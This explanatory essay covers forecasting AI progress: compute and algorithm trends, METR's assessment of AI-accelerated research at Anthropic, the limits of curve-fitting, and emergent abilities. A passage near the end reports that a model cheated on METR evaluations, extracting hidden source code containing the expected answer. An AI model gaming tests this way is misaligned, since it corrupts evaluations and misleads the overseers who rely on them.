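| Cost of the largest training runs | 2.4-fold (about 2 to 3) | 2016 to 2024 |
| Computation per dollar of chip | about 1.4-fold | to 2023 |
| Training compute | 4- to 5-fold | since 2010 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, language models | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 2012 to 2023 |

Multiplying the last two rows gives growth in effective compute of 7-fold to 26-fold a year, so the example's 15-fold is a round middle value.

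Part of what people call algorithmic progress may appear only when developers also use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested important innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain, out of a total that earlier estimates put in the tens of thousands. The paper attributes much of the rest to the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with scale.

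### Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answers

Since 2024, developers have put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, where rewarding a model for a correct answer makes it more likely to repeat the steps that led there. Developers used this method to produce "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

The change coincided with faster progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster from April 2024, and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October of that year. When Epoch AI compared possible explanations, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit three measures best. In that fit, reasoning models got a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration.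 Reinforcement learning, reasoning steps and compute used for answers all increased within a few months of each other, so how much each contributed can't be determined from the data.

Part of this growth can only happen once. A developer can raise reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of training compute, a fiftyfold increase on top of the growth in total compute, but can't repeat that increase.

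Unlike training compute, the compute used to produce answers has to be paid for at every use. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, the company's charts showed accuracy on a mathematics exam rising roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute used per answer. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required several times more compute than the one before.

Developers can also run a model many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 90% chance in 22. This method is useful only where somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Real attempts also often share the same mistake, so they are not independent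 and the gain is smaller.

### Limits of money, power and chips

The size of the economy eventually limits inputs that grow exponentially. If the largest training run costs a billion dollars in 2027 and the cost keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, it reaches about 80 billion dollars in 2032 and 1.1 trillion in 2035, about 1% of current annual world output. Investors might pay that if the models earned enough, but the trend could hardly continue for five more years, because a single run would then cost most of what the world now produces in a year.

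In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied four possible limits on the growth of training compute: electric power, chip production, training data, and delays when very many chips exchange results. They concluded that training compute could probably keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, which would make the largest run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. Power and chips were the tightest constraints. A run of that size would need several gigawatts, comparable to the output of several large nuclear reactors, and chipmakers would have to expand their capacity for advanced packaging and high-speed memory. The projection also assumes that companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

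Slower growth in compute would slow progress but not stop it. If compute grew only twofold a year and algorithms still improved threefold, effective compute would grow sixfold, and the loss in the earlier example would fall by about 9% a year instead of 13%. The slowdown in progress would probably be larger than this, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, but it could be smaller if AI took over enough of the research.

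### How AI could speed up AI research

AI developers now use their own models for much of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote code in the ordinary way until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024.

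Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that an eightfold increase in code implies a large gain in research output, though not necessarily an eightfold one. Assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, he finds that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output in every standard economic model he tried. The result depends heavily on that assumption, since AI models can easily produce long-winded code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

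The effect on future progress depends on how strong the feedback is. Nine economists studied this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In a note for METR (2026), two of them say they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback from capability to research, and others only to fully autonomous growth. They ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

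A simplified equation, of a kind that economists use for the growth of ideas, shows what that means. Let *Q* be the quality of the algorithms and *g* its growth rate. Then

*g* = *k* × *X*^*λ* × *Q*^(*λf* − *d*).

*X* stands for the research inputs that AI doesn't supply, such as human researchers and the compute for experiments, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes how much faster research goes with more effort. It is usually below 1, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent *f* measures the feedback from better algorithms to research. Doubling the quality of the algorithms multiplies research effort by 2^*f*, because better models are better assistants. The exponent *d* describes how quickly ideas become harder to find.

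If *X* stays constant, the result depends on whether *λf*, the boost from better AI, is smaller or larger than *d*, the growing difficulty.

- If *λf* is smaller than *d*, growth fades. Quality still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If they are equal, growth stays exponential and every doubling takes the same time.
- If *λf* is larger than *d*, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last.

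In every row of the table, the first doubling takes eight months. Depending on the row, each later doubling takes 25% longer than the one before, the same time, or 20% less.

| Feedback | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the growing difficulty | 66 months | 266 months |
| Equal to it | 40 months | 80 months |
| Stronger than it | 27 months | 36 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total. No real process can double infinitely many times, so hyperbolic growth has to end when something else becomes scarce. It could still produce a very large change before then.

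If the other inputs, *X*, grow at a constant rate *x* and *λf* is smaller than *d*, progress settles at the steady rate *λx*/(*d* − *λf*), compared with *λx*/*d* without feedback. When *λf* is half of *d*, feedback doubles the rate of progress, even though it is only half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. The growth would still fade if the other inputs stopped growing.

Nobody knows these exponents well. The economists are least certain how much better models speed up algorithmic progress, and they describe their own estimates as a first draft. They list several things that could stall an acceleration, including shortages of data, training compute, or compute for experiments. Models might also get better at research and development without getting much better at anything else. The economists do not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and they cannot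 rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers have observed that agents so far gather only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a new agent could produce a burst of progress as it makes all the improvements within its reach, then much less until a better agent replaces it. A few months of rapid gains would not be enough to distinguish such a burst from lasting feedback.

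### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. A small team examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, at the company's invitation. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

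Anthropic showed METR much more than outsiders usually see. thezvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores of unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Some topics were off limits in the interviews, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

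METR's main calculation used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate, which Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, but it did not include all of these models.

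The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of analysing the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some of the 1.9 could then be a return to a normal pace, which would also explain the lower figure for the whole industry. The index also has the usual bias towards tasks that are easy to check.

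METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was already growing before the acceleration, and only faster growth in compute could explain faster progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled, this would mean that without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, can't explain why it has lasted.

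Staff reported far larger effects in informal polls on the company's messaging system. Users of the best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company could still be developing models only about twice as fast. Suppose that 55% of the work of developing a model goes 12 times faster and the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The total time is then 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half.

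Most of this help consists of AI assisting human researchers rather than working independently. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The result surprised Lifland and Halstead, and it also surprised Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher who, according to thezvi, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20% to a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

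Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could disclose only that material had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also worked on the 2020 scaling laws, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, but withholding the causes also protects Anthropic's commercial position. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret even the full evidence, and METR's team disagreed among themselves.

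Anthropic's safety rules set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed that threshold.

### Feedback or rising inputs

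The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead think that rising inputs explain much of the speed-up. In the growth equation, *X* may have been growing faster, with less of the change due to *f*. METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because a company can also hire more researchers, buy more data and run more experiments. METR considered several of these explanations and judged them insufficient, but readers have to take most of that judgement on trust.

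The two readings also overlap, because when Anthropic spends more on running AI agents, the resulting progress comes from both AI and a larger budget. An estimate of AI's contribution would naturally include that progress, as would an estimate of the contribution of inputs. Separating the two would require knowing how much faster research would have gone if the agents had improved while spending on them stayed level. Anthropic gave METR data on that spending, but the public figures aren't enough to calculate this.

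Forecasts depend on whether progress comes from larger budgets or better agents. Progress that depends on larger budgets will slow when revenue, power or chips stop keeping pace, however useful the agents are. Better agents could sustain progress for longer, and could accelerate it if the feedback is strong enough. METR's evidence makes it likely that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company, but a doubling over one year is compatible with feedback that either fades or sustains itself.

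## Why early growth does not reveal where a curve is going

Whether AI progress fades or keeps accelerating depends on how strongly AI speeds up AI research. These outcomes follow different curves, but the curves nearly coincide in their early stages, when a forecast would be most useful. Early data therefore give little indication of which curve progress is on.

### Three curves

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate | Doubling time |
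|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | *y* = *y*₀ × e^(*rt*) | *r* | stays the same |
| Logistic | *y* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t_m*))) | *r* × (1 − *y*/*K*) | gets longer |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *A* / (*t_s* − *t*) | 1 / (*t_s* − *t*) | gets shorter |

Each growth rate is the rate at a given moment. In the logistic formula, *K* is the ceiling and *t_m* is the inflection point, the date when the curve reaches half the ceiling. Monthly gains increase until that date and shrink afterward.

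In the hyperbolic formula, *t_s* is the date at which *y* would become infinite. Each doubling uses up half of the remaining time, so it takes half as long as the one before. Raising the bracket to a higher power gives milder versions. With a power of about 3.1, each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, as in the earlier example of strong feedback.

### How small the early difference is

Long before its inflection point, a logistic curve is almost the same as the exponential

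*E* = *K* × e^(*r*(*t* − *t_m*)).

Substituting *E* into the logistic formula gives *y* = *EK*/(*E* + *K*). Dividing this by *E* and by *K* in turn gives

*y*/*E* = *K*/(*E* + *K*) and *y*/*K* = *E*/(*E* + *K*).

The two fractions add up to 1, so

1 − *y*/*E* = *y*/*K*.

The fraction by which a logistic curve has fallen below its matching exponential equals the fraction of its ceiling that it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling the gap is 1%, and at 10% it is 10%.

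The table shows three imaginary time horizons that start from the same exponential, with a doubling time of four months.

| Month | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1.0 hours | 1.0 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 4.0 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 15.7 hours | 13.8 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 60 hours | 39 hours |
| 32 | 256 hours | 204 hours | 72 hours |
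| 40 | 1,024 hours | 506 hours | 91 hours |

The highest and lowest values differ by about two hours in month 16 and by a factor of 11 two years later. One of METR's time-horizon estimates from 2026 has an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and all three values for month 16 lie well inside it.

That interval is unusually wide, but METR (2026) says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. A logistic curve falls to half the value of its matching exponential only at the inflection point, when it has reached half its ceiling. A single measurement of typical precision would therefore not reveal the slowdown before that point.

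Several measurements together do better, partly because some of the error is common to all models and cancels out when they are compared. But a forecaster doesn't know the matching exponential and has to estimate *r* from the same data, and a slightly lower *r* can account for most of the early bending. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting logistic curves to its data, since small changes in the early points can produce very different ceilings. METR also says it has seen no slowdown, which is evidence against a nearby ceiling but gives very little evidence about a distant one.

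Early acceleration is just as easy to miss. Forty months before its end date, the hyperbolic curve in the first table grows by 2.5% a month, and four months later it grows by 2.8%. The noise in most benchmark data would hide this difference.

### The same problem in epidemics

Epidemiologists ran into this problem in the spring of 2020, when governments wanted to know when COVID-19 infections would peak. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded that nobody could precisely forecast the peak while an epidemic was still spreading. They added a lockdown that people could enter and leave to a standard model of infection. They then fitted the model to Spain's daily figures up to 29 March and examined the range of futures compatible with the fit.

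The model matched the past data well, but its 95% range of forecasts ran from the epidemic flattening to continued exponential growth at a slower rate. Infections peaked under the lockdown in only 26% of the futures compatible with the past data. The real peak came around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the outcome doesn't show that the 26% was wrong.

Better data would not have solved the problem. The researchers also generated an artificial epidemic with no errors or gaps in the record. Its lockdown was too weak to stop the growth, and the parameters imply that the doubling time would lengthen from under two days to about a month, with no peak until the virus ran short of people to infect. Yet the futures consistent with these perfect records of the growth phase varied widely, and 3% of them wrongly showed the lockdown succeeding.

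This demonstration shows that a bend in a growth curve is weak evidence of a ceiling, because growth can slow down and settle into a second exponential. If AI progress slowed for a year, the slowdown could be the start of a plateau or a change to a longer doubling time, and the first few months would look much the same in both cases. The demonstration covers only one family of models and doesn't prove that every growing quantity is unpredictable.

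Forecasts improve quickly once the turning point has passed. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of an outbreak's final size settled only when the data extended slightly beyond the turning point. In *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, which covers the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, the method detected turning points five to ten days after they happened. The second wave turned on 24 May. Its estimated maximum was 223 cases with data to 25 May and 271 with data to 29 May, before settling near 249 in early June. An epidemic can turn within days, but if a time horizon doubles every four months and METR publishes a few measurements a year, the same kind of confirmation could take a year or more.

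### How forecast errors grow

None of this makes trends useless for forecasting. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far ahead a simple trend can be trusted. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. To make a forecast, they averaged the last *m* yearly changes and assumed that this average would continue for *τ* years. If *s* is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, the expected squared error is

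*s*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The *τ* in the bracket comes from future shocks. Each shock moves the curve permanently, so the shocks accumulate, and this part of the squared error grows in proportion to time. The *τ*²/*m* comes from not knowing the true trend. An error in the estimated slope repeats every year, so the resulting forecast error grows in proportion to *τ*, and its square in proportion to *τ*². More past data reduces this part but has no effect on future shocks. The factor in front of the bracket accounts for having to estimate *s* as well.

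With ten years of data, the typical error is 4.3 times as large for a ten-year forecast as for a one-year forecast, and 7.4 times as large for a twenty-year forecast. These errors are measured on a logarithmic scale, so they compound. If the typical one-year error is 10% in either direction, the typical twenty-year error is about a factor of two.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, using only the previous five yearly changes for each forecast. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but to match their overall size, they had to allow for shocks that partly carry over into the next year. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons, though there was too little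 data to be sure.

The results support extrapolating a trend for a limited time with realistic error bars. They probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers left out the 13 of their 66 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full period, including nuclear power. A forecaster partway through a promising trend can't make that selection. Knowing more about the causes doesn't necessarily improve forecasts much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on cumulative production were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time alone, and that the two were usually wrong in the same direction.

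Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. If Farmer and Lafond's fitted relation held for a time horizon that doubles every seven months, seven years of data would give a three-year forecast of 35-fold growth, with a typical error of about tenfold in either direction. This calculation extrapolates beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their sample, and METR's data points have so far stayed closer to their trend line than such large shocks would suggest. But an error half as large on a logarithmic scale would still be about threefold.

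### A forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released in November 2025), and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, already in the past. METR had reported that its own logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future.

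A second model splits capability into the ability of the base model and the reasoning that developers have added since 2024. Each part follows its own logistic curve, and reasoning multiplies the base model's ability. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

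The logistic curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 compared with 340, but this is weaker evidence for the logistic curve than it seems. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimises errors in its logarithm. On the first measure, a one-hour error for a recent model adds far more to the total than a tenfold error on GPT-2's two seconds, so the last few points largely determine the curve. The logistic curve also has three adjustable values where the exponential has two, and it was tested only on the data used to fit it.

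The paper's results show how much the fitting method matters. Another of its models lets both base ability and reasoning grow exponentially. With the reasoning part set close to zero, that model is practically the same as METR's simple exponential, so it should be able to match the data at least as well. But its error was more than eight times larger, because the researchers had fitted it to success rates on individual tasks instead.

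Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast themselves. They consider continued exponential growth plausible.

### Eight curves tested on unseen data

Two months later, Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to the earliest four or five points, measured the errors on later models, then added one more point and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months. This is a fairer test than fitting all the data at once, because a very flexible curve can fit the noise in past data closely and then predict the next model badly.

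The eight candidates, in order of increasing growth, were:

1. a straight line
2. separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models
3. a line with at most one change of slope
4. a line that steepens logarithmically
5. a quadratic
6. a power law
7. an exponential
8. a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date

For METR's data, Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so an exponential there means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

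The separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on three of the four measures, but several of the steeper curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Because small changes in the data affected the ranking, Epoch AI removed points one at a time, or a tenth of the data in one block, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. It describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

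None of the eight curves that Epoch AI compared levels off at a ceiling, so the study didn't test the plateau that Ge and colleagues proposed. Epoch AI also allowed the logarithmic and quadratic curves to bend only upwards, though a slowdown could have shown up as a lower slope in the second or third curve. The researchers chose the curves after they knew that reasoning models had changed the field. Holding back data tests how well a curve predicts, but it can't remove that hindsight.

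### What has happened since

Enough time has passed to test both studies roughly. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the simple curve's inflection point, and METR's original estimate for it was 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve that passed near that value would have a ceiling of less than about five hours. Within weeks of the simple curve's publication, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a very wide interval that started at 5 hours, which was evidence that the curve's ceiling was too low.

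The two-part model held up longer because it allowed for further gains from reasoning. Extending METR's older trend from GPT-5 gives a time horizon of about 7 hours for July 2026. If the two-part forecast was near that value, it could not rise much above 14 hours, because a logistic component can at most double after its inflection point.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a much higher figure for recent models. Citing The Information's account of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, he reports that GPT-6 Astra and other models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both forecasts were too low. The seven-month exponential would have given only about 8 hours when Astra came out in September, and the plateau forecast would have fallen further behind over time.

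These newer measurements have their own problems. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, around when the forecasts were due to diverge, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its usual software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Measurement errors of this kind can be as large as the difference between two forecasts.

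Evidence from real work is less dramatic, as Naam points out, but it also shows progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that the agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the rise may not be due only to better ability.

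Epoch AI's main finding has held up better. In the same report, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's version. That is about the new, faster rate, which fits the separate straight lines well. METR found that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in pace after October 2025, which fits a steeper curve or another change of slope. The newer data make an early plateau less likely but don't show which of the other curves is right.

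### Every exponential must end

People often reply that no exponential lasts, so AI progress must soon level off. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI progress to bacteria that multiply until they reach the edge of the dish. The essay lists five limits on AI, any one of which would be enough to stop exponential growth: computing power, algorithms, training data, the slow pace of scientific experiments, and the unpredictability of the world.

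The curve will flatten, but the important question is when, as the essay acknowledges. Its author expects this to happen within a factor of ten of the present level of human knowledge. A commenter also expects an S-curve, but with a ceiling far above human level, because neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, computers run much faster, and the birth canal limits the size of the human brain.

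The author replies that an AI which had learned everything in the available text would still have to gather new knowledge from the world, and that this is slow. This is a good reason to expect slower progress in fields that depend on experiments, but it doesn't show where progress would level off. A limit also stops applying once somebody finds a way around it. For example, the author cited an estimate that high-quality text would run out within a year, but developers have since made large gains through reinforcement learning, which relies less on new human text.

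Anthropic's revenue growth certainly has to slow. Annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and Reuters, citing a source, put it above $65 billion at the end of July 2026. It grew sevenfold in seven months, doubling about every two and a half months. At that pace it would pass the world's current annual output, roughly $110 trillion, in the autumn of 2028.

This gives only the latest possible date for the bend. Logistic curves with ceilings of $200 billion and $5 trillion can both pass exactly through the two revenue figures. The first would have reached its inflection point about two months after July, and the second would reach it in late 2027. Those dates are only about a year apart, but the company's final size differs by a factor of 25. Capability is even harder to forecast, because it has no known maximum comparable to the limit that world output sets on revenue.

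### How S-curves can add up to a long exponential

A long exponential can also consist of many shorter curves that each level off. Suppose a new technology takes off each year, with a ceiling eight times as high as the last one's. The newest makes up most of the total, which grows about eightfold a year even though every technology in it eventually stops improving. If the ceilings were all the same height, the total would grow only by a fixed amount each year.

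Technologies can also multiply each other's effects, as base models and reasoning do in the model by Ge and colleagues. If a new method arrives each year and each one eventually makes models eight times as capable, capability again doubles about every four months on average. The individual S-curves appear as small waves around a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

Ge and colleagues prove a related result for a fixed number of logistic curves multiplied together, with evenly spaced inflection points. At first, all the curves grow exponentially and their growth rates add up. Each curve stops contributing once it passes its inflection point, so the combined growth rate of five curves falls from about 5 to 4, then 3, and so on to zero. The product can still grow for a long time. METR's data since 2024 show faster growth, so this simplified version doesn't describe them. Something new had to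 start contributing, as reasoning did.

Under this account, extending the exponential assumes that new methods will keep arriving often enough, and be powerful enough, to sustain it. The record since 2019 makes that assumption reasonable for the near future. If new methods stopped arriving, growth would continue for a while as existing methods approached their limits, and the first months of the slowdown would be hard to distinguish from the usual gap between methods.

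## Why smooth trends do not show which abilities come next

Even someone who knew exactly which curve AI progress was following could predict only how much better models will be on average, not what new abilities they will have. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues gave the first clear account of this difference in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They pointed out that loss falls so regularly with scale that developers can plan expensive training runs around it, yet they can't say in advance which specific abilities the finished model will have.

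### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

One example is the addition of three-digit numbers by versions of GPT-3. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Loss fell smoothly as the models got larger, but someone who had tested only the smaller versions would have had little reason to expect that a larger one could add.

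Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's abilities to predicting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a language model learns to predict. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in a million, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0 as the model learns to add. The average loss then falls by only 0.000005, which is too little to notice.

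Language models also accept any text as input, so nobody can test everything they might do. The video game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-play, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. A forecaster therefore has to guess both which test scores will jump and which tests are worth writing.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

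*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of sudden jumps in ability. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a typical chart, scores stay near random guessing while training compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then rise steeply.

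Experts can easily misread a flat trend, as happened with Word in Context, a test of understanding what words mean in a sentence. GPT-3 scored no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the network design or the training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM with about eight times as much compute and no such design change, and PaLM beat chance.

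The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while two older models with more than twice as many parameters did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A threshold measured in one family of models may therefore be wrong for the next.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task has *L* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting the whole task right is

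*P*(success) = *p*^*L*.

For a task with 50 steps, this gives:

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 61% |

Accuracy on each step rises by a tenth from the first row to the last, while success on the whole task rises more than a hundredfold. A short test exaggerates the effect. A model with a success rate of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of solving none of 100 such problems, so it would often look incapable of the task.

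Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models that added four-digit numbers and multiplied two-digit ones. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of marking it right or wrong, the jumps turned into steady improvement. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under the original scoring. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first.

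The reply shows that a jump in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. It also suggests measuring partial success to get earlier warning. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on several of their tasks was improving while the scores were still flat, though they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise.

But users often need the whole task done. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. For someone who needs a working program, a rise in the success rate from 0.5% to 61% is a new ability, even if the accuracy on each line improved smoothly. Small errors in forecasting the accuracy on each step also lead to large errors in the predicted success rate. If a forecaster expects 97% accuracy on each step, the predicted success rate on 50 steps is 22%. The actual rate is 13% if the true accuracy is 96%, and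 36% if it is 98%.

The steps in real tasks are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that corrects its own mistakes can do better than the formula predicts, and one that misinterprets the instructions at the start can fail every later step. Accuracy on individual steps is therefore a useful warning sign, but it is not enough to calculate success on long tasks.

Some jumps still appear when performance is scored on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two exam benchmarks, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. Results stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. This held for accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from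 the correct answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, such as the length and variety of the words a model produces. That study used small models and measured things that few users care about, so it is weaker evidence about useful abilities.

### How well researchers can predict scores

A smooth measure can still be hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) examines why. On a set of school science questions, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer rose reliably with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared that probability with those of the wrong options, as a multiple-choice test does, only 40% showed as strong a relation with compute.

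For example, a small model might assign 30% probability to the correct option and 25%, 25% and 20% to the other three, and so get the question right. A larger model might assign 40% to the correct option but 45% to a wrong one, and so get the question wrong even though it gave the correct option a higher probability than the small model did. Switching to the Brier score had removed jumps in the earlier paper, but here it did little to restore predictability.

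Developers would still like to predict a large model's scores from small ones. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got fairly good results with a simple formula. If *Q* is accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero, and *C* is training compute, then

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^*α*,

with different constants *A* and *α* for each benchmark. The researchers, working at Apple, fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the score. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The usual alternative is to predict loss first and then the score from the loss, and they found that this adds the errors of the two steps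 together.

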